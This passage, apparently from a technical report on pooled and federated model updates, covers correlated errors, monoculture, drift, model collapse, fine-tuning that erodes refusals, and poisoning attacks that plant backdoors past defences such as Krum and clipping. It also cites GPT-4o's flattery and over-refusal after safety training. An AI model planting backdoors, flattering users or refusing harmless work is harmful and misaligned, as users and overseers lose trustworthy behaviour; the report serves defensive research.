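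A reward can also affect conversations it was never meant for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example, in which the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, and the reward used to train it turned out to favour answers that mentioned creatures. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so these were about 78 times as common per response there as elsewhere. The other third appeared in conversations with people who had not chosen Nerdy. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, because the same parameters produce both kinds of answer.

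### When a thousand instances fail together

Suppose each of 1,000 instances has a 1% chance of failing at its next task. If the failures are independent, about 10 instances will fail, with a standard deviation of 3.1, and more than 20 failures will be rare. Now suppose all the instances get the same task, and whenever one would fail, they all would. The average is still 10 failures, but there is a 99% chance that none fail and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do, which makes the standard deviation 99.5.

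With a failure probability of $p$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between any two instances, the variance in the number of failures is

$$np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho],$$

and the group is as reliable as $n/[1+(n-1)\rho]$ independent instances would be.

| Correlation between instances | Average failures | Standard deviation | Equivalent number of independent instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.1 | 1,000 |
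| 0.01 | 10 | 10.4 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 31.6 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 99.5 | 1 |

The average failure rate is the same in these cases, but whether failures happen together matters to whoever has to deal with them. A team that can rescue 30 instances at a time can't handle 1,000 at once. It also matters for second opinions. A majority vote of three independent models that each err 1% of the time is wrong about 0.03% of the time, while a vote of three copies that always err together is still wrong 1% of the time.

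Identical models produce failures like these only when the instances meet the same case, or at least the same trigger, such as a new date format or a sudden change in prices. If 1,000 people ask unrelated questions and the model gets 1% of such questions wrong, there will again be about 10 failures, give or take 3. But a bad update also raises the failure rate for everyone. If the rate goes from 1% to 5%, the expected number of failures goes from 10 to 50, even if the failures remain independent. This is closer to what happened with GPT-4o, whose new tendency to flatter affected conversations on all sorts of subjects.

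### How alike are the errors of language models?

Copies of one language model can answer the same question differently, because their answers involve some randomness, but they still make many of the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation of about 0.68 between the errors of copies of the same model on 50 questions, ranging from 0.59 for a Llama model to 0.83 for a Mistral model. By the formula above, ten such copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. When ten of them traded in a simulated prediction market, the market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy. The difference is within the margin of error, but there is no sign that ten copies did better than one.

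Using models from different companies gives only limited protection against shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, against 13% at random. Pairs of accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often than pairs of inaccurate ones, even when they came from different companies.

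Shared errors are hard to measure because accurate models often agree by chance. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, subtract this chance agreement and count two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They still find that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

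Models also agree because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two unrelated models are each right on 95% of the easy questions and 55% of the hard ones, and a test has equal numbers of both. Based on their overall accuracy of 75%, we would expect them to agree on 62.5% of questions by chance, but they will agree on 70.5%. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) therefore argues that no measure of excess agreement is neutral, because the result depends on what the researcher assumes independent models would do.

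*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, but this is weak evidence that the models share a flaw. An event that surprises everyone makes all the forecasts wrong in the same direction. Two forecasters who gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any flaw. Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data.

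Treating another company's model as an independent check on a shared update would be unsafe. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers without an answer key. The graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and accuracy explained only part of this. A grader that shares a model's misconception will mark the resulting wrong answer as correct.

### Is it bad for everyone to use one model?

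*Algorithmic monoculture* is the use of a single algorithm across a whole field. The name comes from farms that plant one crop and can lose all of it to one disease. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that monoculture can do harm even without an unusual shock. In the paper's model, two firms hire one person each, in random order, and each firm can use its own evaluator or an algorithm that both can buy.

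An independent evaluator can help a firm even when it is no more accurate than the algorithm. Suppose the two are equally accurate. If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second gets the algorithm's second choice. If that firm uses its own evaluator instead, and the evaluator agrees with the algorithm about the best candidate, the firm takes the evaluator's second choice and expects to do equally well. If they disagree, the firm takes the evaluator's first choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, in some common models of ranking, this candidate is better on average than a second choice.

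If the algorithm becomes slightly more accurate, each firm may gain by switching to it whatever the other does, but part of that gain comes from taking good candidates from its rival. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under their conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which both firms adopt the algorithm and hire weaker candidates on average than if neither had.

Raghavan has since argued that critics exaggerate the danger. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply to the worry that one shared algorithm could shut some people out of every job. If the number of jobs is fixed, they say, the same number of people go without one whether firms use one algorithm or many. They accept that many algorithms bring in more information, but point out that firms could all use a single algorithm that combines them, if that proves practical. *Price of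 Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models.

Simulations by Kim and colleagues support parts of both arguments. In them, 20 firms with the same vacancy each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If each firm had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have had no interviews. With language models picked at random, about 20% had none, and if all the firms had used the same ranking, 75% would have had none. But when each firm could hire only one person, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better under a single shared model, because anyone it ranked highly had several offers to choose from. The firms did best when they all used the latest models, because the models' accuracy outweighed the drawback of their similarity.

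The strongest part of this defence depends on the number of jobs being fixed, because one applicant's loss is then another's gain. Most pooled models do tasks where losses aren't offset in this way. If a shared hospital model underestimates the risk to a certain kind of patient, no other patient benefits, and the same mistake can occur at every hospital that runs it.

### The same channel carries the repair

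Hedden and Raghavan point out that faults may be easier to find and remove when one algorithm makes all the decisions, an argument for monoculture that applies well beyond hiring. Suppose a fault shows up once in 10,000 uses, and 1,000 instances each handle 100 tasks a day. If they share a model, the fault appears about ten times a day, and engineers who collect the reports can spot the pattern within a week. If each instance had learned separately and had its own equally rare fault, each fault would appear about once in 100 days, and engineers would have to trace 1,000 different faults.

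Once engineers understand the fault, one correction can reach everyone. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the old GPT-4o for all its users, and the change to the system prompt took effect even faster. In Chang and Shokri's experiment, shrinking 104 numbers in the shared model would have reduced the average gap across all 51 parties at the next download.

The repair doesn't undo what instances did in the meantime, such as giving advice that people followed over that weekend in April. The number of people exposed depends on how quickly the update spread and how quickly engineers withdrew it, which is one reason to use a staged rollout. A repair can also arrive too late for the next version. OpenAI removed the reward behind the goblins and filtered its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training, so the company had to add an instruction to suppress the goblins.

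A repair from a single contributor is diluted just as an error would be. To reach every instance at full strength, it has to be made in something all the contributors share, such as the labelling rules, the reward, the training program or the released model.

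## How can a population of models drift over many updates?

OpenAI could undo the update that made GPT-4o flatter users because one release had caused the problem and the previous version still worked. A pooled model can also go wrong gradually, and then there may be no single bad update to withdraw. This can happen because the world changes faster than the model does, because the model's outputs change the data it later trains on, or because new training overwrites old behaviour. Frequent retraining on fresh data helps the model keep up with the world, but it can make the other two problems worse.

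### Changes that reach some contributors first

Concept drift rarely reaches everyone at once. *Federated Learning under Distributed Concept Drift* (Jothimurugesan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a news event that makes "war" the most likely word after "Ukraine". Some people start typing it days before others. If 30% of users have switched, a model that gives everyone the same answer is wrong for at least 30% of users, however well it is trained.

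An overall average can hide such a change, so Jothimurugesan and colleagues have each contributor check its own data. Their method, FedDrift, keeps several shared models and moves contributors between them as their data change:

1. Each contributor tests all the current models on its newest data and picks the one with the lowest loss.
2. If even that loss is worse than its best loss at the previous step by more than a threshold $\delta$, the contributor starts a new model of its own.
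3. For every pair of models $i$ and $j$, contributors measure $L_{ij}$, the loss of model $i$ on the data behind model $j$. The server then calculates the distance $\max(L_{ij}-L_{ii},\,L_{ji}-L_{jj},\,0)$.
4. The server merges models whose distance is below $\delta$ by averaging their parameters, and each remaining group trains its model by federated averaging.

The server repeats the comparison at every step because two new models of the same change may at first be too poorly trained to look alike.

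The table gives average accuracy over five runs. The last column is for an idealised method that knows which contributors belong together.

| Data | One model, no adaptation | Best rival method | FedDrift | True groups known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial (CIRCLE), two concepts | 88.4% | 96.0% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Artificial (SINE), two concepts | 52.1% | 98.5% | 97.4% | 98.5% |
| Artificial (SEA), two concepts | 86.5% | 88.0% | 87.3% | 87.8% |
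| Handwritten digits, four concepts | 83.0% | 83.0% | 93.8% | 94.3% |
| Satellite images | 58.6% | 58.9% | 64.8% | Not tested |

FedDrift had a large lead when several changes happened at once, though it was not the best method on every dataset. The first four tests used ten simulated contributors. Their averages leave out the steps at which the drift occurred, so they measure how well each method recovers but capture little of the damage before recovery.

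The satellite images contain real changes. The task was to identify buildings and land use in five world regions over 16 years, with each region as a contributor. After 2014, when single-unit housing became more common in the African images, a model trained on all regions was 48% accurate there and 66% elsewhere. FedDrift switched Africa to a model it had created for Oceania, then gave Africa its own model starting in 2016.

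FedDrift has to send more models than ordinary federated averaging, and everyone receives models that may have been trained on a single contributor's data, which weakens privacy. It also assumes every contributor takes part in every round, which phones can't do.

Some changes don't need a second model. *FedDAA* (2025) separates changes in the right answers from changes in the inputs or in how common each answer is. If people start photographing more snow, one model can learn to recognise snowy scenes for everyone, but it can't satisfy two groups who want different answers to the same input. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Federated Learning under Concept Drift* (Peng, Zhang and Tang, 2025) finds that performance depends on whether the drift is periodic, gradual or random.

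### How closely can a model follow a moving target?

Even when a change reaches everyone at once, the shared model lags behind it. Suppose the best value of a parameter rises by 1 between rounds, and each round of training closes 10% of the gap between the model's value and the best one. The gap settles at 10, where training removes 1 each round and the next rise adds it back. If training closed half the gap each round, it would settle at 2. But larger steps also make the model react more to which contributors and examples happen to be selected in a round.

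Rizk, Vlaski and Sayed (2020), in *Dynamic Federated Learning*, analyse this trade-off for an optimum that moves at random, with variance $\sigma_q^2$ per round. For a small step size $\mu$, they bound the expected squared distance between the model and the optimum after $i$ rounds by

$$O(\gamma^i)+O(\mu)(\sigma_s^2+\epsilon^2)+O(\mu^{-1})\sigma_q^2 .$$

The first term is the initial error, which fades because $\gamma$ is below 1. The second is noise. Some of it ($\sigma_s^2$) comes from training on a sample of each contributor's data, and the rest ($\epsilon^2$) arises when only some contributors take part and the best model differs between contributors. The last term is the lag. Reducing $\mu$ makes the noise smaller and the lag larger.

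If we write the last two terms as $a\mu+b/\mu$, their sum is smallest at $\mu=\sqrt{b/a}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{ab}$. This minimum is positive whenever there is both noise and drift, so no step size brings the error bound to zero. In a simulation with 20 contributors, seven of them active at a time, Rizk and colleagues found the lowest error at a step size of 0.1.

The proof assumes convex losses and the simulation used synthetic data, so we can't tell from the result how far a real keyboard's model would lag. The result does show a conflict with the convergence proofs for federated averaging described earlier. Those proofs require the contributors' step size to shrink over time, but a system following a moving optimum must keep its steps large enough to catch up.

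### When the model changes its own training data

A keyboard that trains on typing it has influenced can reinforce its own suggestions. Suppose 60% of people would end a message with "thanks" and 40% with "cheers". The keyboard suggests "thanks" to everyone, and a fifth of the people who would have typed "cheers" accept it. In the next training set, 68% of messages end with "thanks".

If users' own preferences stay the same, the share of messages ending with "thanks" stays at 68% in later training sets. If accepting the suggestion becomes a habit, another fifth of the remaining "cheers" users switch in every cycle, and after ten cycles about 96% of messages end with "thanks". In both cases each new model accurately matches its training data, so a test on those data would find nothing wrong.

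Researchers call the study of such loops *performative prediction*. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data its own use produces, as the 68% model is here. *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction* (2026) credits Juan Perdomo and colleagues with finding conditions under which repeated retraining settles at a stable point that is nearly optimal. But *ProFL* (2024), which studies the problem in federated learning, warns that a stable model can be far from the one that would do best once its effects on people are counted. Engineers therefore can't assume that retraining has reached a good result just because it has settled.

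The loop can also change who supplies the data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a *sampling feedback loop*, in which a system's decisions reduce the data it collects from one group. In extreme cases, that group disappears from the training set. Departures from a pool, described earlier, could start such a loop.

### Model collapse and the case for keeping old data

Models that generate text or images can train directly on their own output. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported that doing this repeatedly leads to *model collapse*. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises their finding that the model first loses rare material and later produces a narrow range of outputs that no longer resembles the original data.

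Sampling alone can start the drift. Suppose a phrase appears in 1% of texts and the next model learns from 100 generated texts. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the phrase ($0.99^{100}$). If the next model then never produces the phrase, no later generation can learn it.

*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) restates the mathematical result for a bell curve. Each generation estimates a mean and variance using only samples from the previous generation. The variance eventually shrinks to zero, while the expected squared distance from the original distribution grows without limit.

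Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that collapse is avoidable if developers keep the original data and add each generation's output to them. Qiao and colleagues also restate a later result for the bell curve. If each generation adds $n$ samples to everything that came before, the expected variance settles at

$$\frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt n)}{\pi/\sqrt n}$$

of its original value. That is about 98% for $n=100$ and 84% for $n=10$. Keeping everything becomes expensive, so a developer might train each generation on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) reports that this leads to slow degradation.

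*Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) identifies eight definitions of "model collapse" in the literature. According to the paper, many prominent studies unrealistically assume that developers delete all their data after every generation.

That objection is weaker for pooled systems that delete data to protect privacy. For example, Google can't reuse old Gboard uploads once their decryption keys have expired. But people keep typing their own words, so each new collection contains fresh human data. The risk would be greater for an assistant that writes most of the text its successor learns from.

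### Models that learn from one another

In *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) tested three copies of a language model with 350 million parameters. They first trained two copies on different sets of science questions and the third on school mathematics questions. They then fine-tuned the copies for 15 generations on 12,500 examples at a time, including text from all three.

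When half the examples were generated, the copies learned one another's specialities. Vu and colleagues describe a model's loss on another's task falling from about 3 to about 2, matching the specialist's. The models' performance on each task also became much more similar. Errors rose as the generated share approached 100%. Moderate exchange was therefore useful, though it made the models more likely to share strengths and weaknesses.

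Whether such a network collapses also depends on which models learn from which. In one example network from *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026), one model trains only on its own output, and a second learns from both the first model and a stable source. Both collapse, because the first model's growing errors keep reaching the second. In the same network, a third model learns from stable sources, and a fourth learns only from the third. Neither collapses, even though the fourth has no direct access to real data.

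In a pooled system, a contributor that trains on its own output would also get back the shared model, which would reflect everyone else's real data. By Wu and colleagues' reasoning, this should make training on its own output less dangerous. But their proofs cover linear regression and similar statistical estimates from generated data, so they don't establish that averaging neural networks' parameters has the same effect.

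Qiao and colleagues find that keeping old data may not be enough to preserve variety if each contributor also filters new data against its own records. Suppose a hospital adds synthetic patient records to its training set but, to protect quality, keeps only those that look most like its own patients. It will reject realistic records of conditions it rarely sees. In their bell-curve model, the average then moves to the hospital's preferred type of patient and the variance shrinks towards zero, even though the hospital never deletes anything. Qiao and colleagues reduced this loss of variety in experiments by having several institutions build a common reference for the filter without exchanging raw records.

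There is still little direct evidence on whether federated learning spreads collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls the question largely unexplored.

### When new learning overwrites old behaviour

*Catastrophic forgetting* is the loss of earlier abilities when a neural network learns something new. The same parameters support many behaviours, and ordinary training on new data doesn't penalise damage to behaviours that the data don't test, such as a chatbot's refusal of dangerous requests.

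*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) fine-tuned two language models, Llama 2 and Mistral, on mathematics problems, sentiment labels and code. None of the data was harmful, but afterwards both models complied with harmful requests more often.

In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) measured the effect of successive updates by fine-tuning a Llama 2 chatbot on medical questions, then legal tasks, then code, with 5,000 examples for each. Their safety score averages the model's refusal rate, truthfulness and freedom from bias.

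| Llama 2 chatbot | Safety | Skill at the new tasks | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the updates | 91.4 | 38.2 | 46.1 |
| After three ordinary updates | 43.6 | 62.7 | 44.8 |
| After three updates with SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 | 45.7 |

Anyone who tested only skill and general knowledge would have thought the ordinary updates were a success. The fall in safety, if spread evenly over three updates, is a loss of about 22% of the remaining score each time. A Mistral model's safety score fell from 88.7 to 39.2.

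SafeAnchor estimates which directions of parameter change affect safe behaviour and removes most of each update's movement along them. It also penalises differences between the model's answers to safety questions before and after each update. Small permitted changes could still add up, so a separate monitor compares the model's refusal rate with that of the original model. If the rate has fallen by more than 5%, SafeAnchor runs a short period of extra safety training. Guo and colleagues ran 15 checks, three of which triggered this training.

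Safety training between updates can cause a different kind of drift. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Mistral and Llama 3 models on code, German summaries and science questions in all six orders. Ordinary fine-tuning made both models more willing to comply with harmful requests, and how much more depended on the order, especially on which task came last.

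They then mixed 500 safety examples into each task's 5,000 training examples. When they trained Mistral to imitate the example answers, its compliance with harmful requests fell to 51.1 percentage points below the original model's, but its refusals of difficult harmless requests rose by 53.4 points. Training it instead to match the original model's output probabilities on the same examples changed these rates by only 5.4 and 5.1 points. Scores on the three tasks stayed similar, so checking them would not have revealed the increase in refusals of harmless requests.

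Researchers disagree about what causes the loss. *Unforgotten Safety* treats it as ordinary forgetting, while *RefusalGuard* (2026) argues that forgetting alone doesn't explain it and that training damages specific internal patterns behind refusal. Its evidence includes the rapid damage done by training on ten harmful examples, but harmless data may act differently.

Each of these experiments fine-tuned a single model, and the sequences had only three tasks, so they don't show what happens after hundreds of pooled rounds. The outcome would depend largely on whether most contributors' ordinary data weakens refusals in the same way, because averaging removes only errors that contributors don't share.

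### Small losses that pass every test

If each update keeps 99.5% of some desirable behaviour, and the release test rejects any model that has lost more than 1% since the last version, every update passes.

| Updates | Kept since the last version | Kept since the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 95.1% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 77.8% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 60.6% |

A test that compared each model with the original and allowed a total loss of 5% would reject the eleventh update. At one update every five hours, the fastest pace Cursor reports for Composer, the hundredth update would arrive in about three weeks.

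A stricter comparison with the last version wouldn't help much, because the change is too small to measure. If the original model refuses 90% of harmful test prompts and the first update lowers that to 89.55%, engineers would need an independent sample of about 36,000 prompts for each version before the difference reached two standard errors. After 50 such updates, the refusal rate is about 70%, and the 240 prompts that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used would be more than enough to show the difference from the original.

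The steady 0.5% loss is an assumption that simplifies the arithmetic. Real losses may be much less regular. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) cites experiments in which training on harmless instruction data sharply reduced refusals within five steps. An ordinary release test has a good chance of catching a drop like that if it measures refusals.

A fixed baseline is also wrong for behaviour that should change. For example, a keyboard whose predictions still matched those it made in 2020 would not suggest any words coined since then. Engineers need to keep testing refusals of dangerous requests against the original standard, but update the test of next-word accuracy as language changes.

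### Why test results expire

Before releasing a chatbot, a developer or a government institute tests a fixed set of parameters. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that the results stop describing the system if those parameters keep changing in use. Its example is a hypothetical coding assistant that passes its tests and then learns from its users. When it refuses a request, some users say they are security professionals, and many of them are. If training rewards satisfied users, the assistant gradually learns to give in when people object. Six months later, the original report on its refusals is out of date, even though nobody has attacked the assistant.

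The story is hypothetical, and according to the article, continual learning at scale has not arrived for the most advanced models. The fine-tuning experiments support part of the argument, since they measured how far safety scores can move after ordinary training. They did not measure how quickly a live assistant would change.

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, make a similar case and propose a way to test such systems. Evaluators would run many copies through long periods of simulated use, pausing their learning at intervals to test them. They could then use the records to train a monitor that predicts how a deployed system will change. The paper cites measured failures in long conversations, but describes comparable failures from continual parameter changes only as plausible.

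They also explain why their proposal might fail. Small differences in experience could lead to very different behaviour later, just as small differences in the atmosphere limit weather forecasts. A system might also settle into one of several patterns of behaviour, only some of which appear in simulation. Even many good runs therefore can't rule out a harmful pattern, though a single bad run can reveal one.

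Pacchiardi and colleagues think testing after every change is infeasible when each user's copy learns separately. Pooled updating makes testing easier if all instances run the same release, because evaluators have only one new model to test after each update. They still have to finish before the next release replaces it, and a thorough expert evaluation could easily take longer than five hours.

Oxford AIGI suggests also monitoring the model's internal mechanisms, in the hope that damage will show there before it affects behaviour, but acknowledges that suitable tools don't yet exist. Such monitoring could also mislead. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tracked a direction in the models' internal activity that earlier research had linked to refusal. On Mistral, training on example answers changed this direction more than training to match the original model's outputs did, yet the resulting model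 complied with fewer harmful requests. Judging the two models by this direction alone would have favoured the less safe one.

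## How much damage can a malicious contributor do?

When updates are combined by plain averaging, one malicious contributor can outweigh all the others. A shared model can drift even when every contributor is honest, but averaging dilutes any one contributor's mistake. An attacker in a pool of 1,000 can cancel that dilution by sending an update 1,000 times as large.

Attackers can poison a model in two ways. In *data poisoning*, they change the training examples and let the normal program compute the update. In *model poisoning*, they control the software on the device and write the update themselves. Model poisoning can do more harm, but the attacker has to break into the device first. Data poisoning is hard to notice because the coordinator can't audit contributors' private data (Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues, *The Federation Strikes Back*, 2024).

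Attackers' aims also differ. An *untargeted* attack makes the model worse at everything. A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. A keyboard with a backdoor might suggest a certain brand after one particular phrase and otherwise work normally.

### Limiting each contribution

The simplest defence is clipping, which differential privacy already uses. If the server shrinks any update longer than $C$ to length $C$ before averaging all $n$ updates, one contributor can move the result by at most $C/n$. With $C=1$ and $n=1{,}000$, that is 0.001, however large the original update was. A group of $m$ contributors can move the result by at most $mC/n$, so the damage depends on the group's share of the pool.

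Federated averaging also needs a limit on weight, or a contributor could regain its influence by exaggerating how much data it has.

These limits apply to a single round. If a group with 1% of the weight pushes in the same direction for 1,000 rounds, it could in principle move the model by $10C$. Updates from honest contributors will counteract the change if it makes the model worse on their data, but they may not counteract a backdoor, because that data may never include the input that triggers it.

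Differential privacy limits a contributor's influence over the whole of training. Suppose the model has a one-in-a-million chance of ending up with some hidden behaviour when no contributor is malicious. At $\varepsilon=0.994$, the strongest Gboard guarantee mentioned earlier, one malicious contributor can raise that chance to at most about 2.7 in a million, leaving $\delta$ aside. But the guarantee weakens quickly for groups, because the factor for $k$ contributors is $e^{k\varepsilon}$. Ten contributors could raise the chance to about 2%, and with a few more the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits the chance at all. These are worst-case figures, and the real effect could be much smaller.

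### Averages that resist outliers

*Robust aggregation* replaces the mean with a statistic that extreme values can't move far. Suppose five contributors send the values 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 100 for one parameter. The mean is 20.8. The median, or middle value, is 1.0. A *trimmed mean* drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, which gives about 1.03.

These rules treat each parameter separately. Krum, which Peva Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017, compares whole updates and keeps only one. If the server expects up to $q$ malicious contributors among $n$, Krum adds up each update's squared distances to its $n-q-2$ nearest neighbours and selects the update with the smallest total. With five contributors and $q=1$, Krum counts two neighbours for each update. The totals are 0.01 for each value of 1.0, 0.02 for 0.9 and 1.1, and about 19,600 for 100, so Krum selects 1.0.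 A variant called Multi-Krum selects several updates and averages them.

These rules also treat an honest contributor with unusual data as an outlier. In the last column of the table, all five contributors are honest and their values are 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1.

| Rule | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 100 | 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20.8 | 1.6 |
| Mean after clipping at 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.03 | 1.0 |
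| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all produce the same result as if the fifth contributor had sent 1. Clipping preserves part of that contributor's influence, but it also preserves part of the attacker's.

### What robust aggregation costs honest minorities

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) measured this loss of accuracy on handwritten digits. (In computer science, *Byzantine* participants are ones that may behave in any way.) The test had 20 contributors, none of them malicious, and some digits were much more common than others. When every contributor had a similar mix of digits, all the rules were about 98 to 99% accurate. When the mixes differed, plain averaging was still 98.8% accurate, but Krum fell to 89.9% and the median to 80.4%. The models trained with Krum and the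 median had learned only the two or three most common digits.

Language models also lose accuracy when updates are combined with a median instead of a mean. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) trained a next-word model on Reddit posts with no attack under way, and its accuracy was 19.3% with the mean and 16.2% with the median. This is consistent with the earlier result that median aggregation left more than half of Reddit users worse off than they would have been alone.

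A robust rule can even help an attacker. In another test by Karimireddy and colleagues, five of 25 contributors copied an honest contributor's updates, which made that contributor's data look more typical than they were. Accuracy was 92.7% with plain averaging, 64.3% with the median and 37.3% with Krum. A filter that looks for suspicious updates could not have singled out the copies, because they were identical to an honest update.

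To reduce the loss of accuracy, Karimireddy and colleagues propose *bucketing*. The server sorts the updates into random groups, averages each group, and applies the robust rule to the group averages, which resemble one another more than the original updates do. Groups of two raised the median's accuracy on the uneven digits from 80.4% to 95.6%. But one malicious update can spoil its whole group. If two of 20 contributors are malicious, they can spoil two of the ten groups, which doubles the malicious share from 10% to 20%.

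*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) argues that bucketing, which averages updates in random groups, may in an unlucky round produce averages no more alike than the original updates, and that this gives an attacker its best opportunity. It proposes averaging each update with its nearest neighbours instead, and reports that this estimated the average of the honest updates more accurately than bucketing throughout its experiment.

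Karimireddy and colleagues recommend a form of clipping that limits how far each update can be from an estimate of the average, such as the previous round's result. Models trained with it reached 98.8% accuracy on the uneven digits and 91.5% against the copying attack, both without bucketing. However, someone has to choose the limit, and the right value depends on how much honest updates differ.

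### An error no rule can remove

Better rules can reduce these errors but not eliminate them. Suppose the server receives 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and its operator knows that at most one of the five contributors is malicious. If the contributor that sent 4 is malicious, the average of the honest contributions is 1. If that contributor is an honest hospital with unusual patients, the average is 1.6. The server receives the same five numbers in both cases, so its estimate must be wrong by at least 0.3 in one of them.

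More generally, let a share $\delta$ of the values lie at a distance $D$ from all the others. The two possible averages are then $\delta D$ apart, and the server's error is at least $\delta D/2$ in one case. If everyone is honest, the variance of the values is $\zeta^2=\delta(1-\delta)D^2$. The squared error that the server can't avoid is therefore at least

$$\left(\frac{\delta D}{2}\right)^2=\frac{\delta\,\zeta^2}{4(1-\delta)}\ \ge\ \frac{\delta\,\zeta^2}{4}.$$

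In the example, $\delta=0.2$ and $\zeta^2=1.44$, which gives 0.09, or an error of 0.3.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove the corresponding result for training. Let $\delta$ be the malicious share of contributors, and let $\zeta^2$ be an upper bound on the average squared difference between an honest contributor's gradient and the honest average. For any training algorithm, there are cases in which the final model's expected squared gradient is at least a constant times $\delta\zeta^2$. The gradient would be zero at the optimum, so this error keeps the model away from it. The error shrinks only if the malicious share falls or the honest contributors become more alike, so running more rounds or adding contributors doesn't reduce it by itself.

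The bound describes the worst case, and Karimireddy and colleagues also give a condition under which training can avoid it. If one model can fit every honest contributor's data, the honest gradients all shrink to zero as training approaches the optimum. Malicious updates then become increasingly easy to distinguish, and a suitable robust rule can reach the optimum, provided the malicious share is small enough relative to the remaining differences among the honest gradients. Large networks often nearly meet this condition when contributors agree on the right answers, but it fails when groups want different answers to the same input.

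### Two readings of the risk

Researchers disagree about how much damage a malicious contributor can do outside the laboratory. Bagdasaryan and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion from a later group that included two Google researchers.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried to plant backdoors in two federated models. One predicted the next word for about 83,000 simulated Reddit users, 100 of whom took part in each round. The other classified photographs for 100 contributors, with ten in each round. Immediately after a single malicious participant took part in one round where the server used plain averaging, the shared model showed the hidden behaviour almost every time, and its accuracy on the main task did not change. One participant could also plant ten backdoors at once, which lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

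The hidden behaviour then faded as honest contributors continued training, though even a weak backdoor lasted more than 20 rounds. Backdoors added near the end of training lasted longer than early ones, and an attacker who took part repeatedly could maintain one. With eight malicious participants in 80,000, the model showed the hidden behaviour about half the time on average. Data poisoning needed far more malicious participants to achieve the same result. The paper gives the number as 400 in one place and as 2.5% of the pool, or about 2,000, in another.

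The Krum defence made the attack easier because it adopts one contributor's whole update, so an attacker only needs to have their update selected. Clipping and added noise worked much better. In rounds of 1,000 participants, the attack still worked if at least 5% were malicious, and some backdoors needed a larger change to the model than the clipping limit allowed. Stricter settings stopped the attack but made the model much worse at its main task.

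In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argue that research on poisoning assumes far too many attackers. Many studies let attackers control 20 to 50% of contributors. For an app like Gboard, with about a billion installations, 25% would be 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1% a realistic upper limit for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, since the attacker must break into each phone, avoid detection and keep up with changes to the app. At their rough price of $25 a phone, 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million. Anyone with that much control over people's phones could also make money more directly, for example by stealing passwords.

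They then tested untargeted attacks at these levels on three datasets, with 1,000 to 34,000 simulated contributors and 25 to 50 in each round. Under plain averaging, model poisoning by 0.01% of contributors lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 82.9% on small photographs and from 85.4% to 76.4% on shopping records. The paper gives inconsistent figures for handwritten characters, with a loss of ten points in the introduction and about two in the results. Shejwalkar and colleagues call plain averaging highly robust on this evidence, but that description is generous given the nine-point loss on shopping records.

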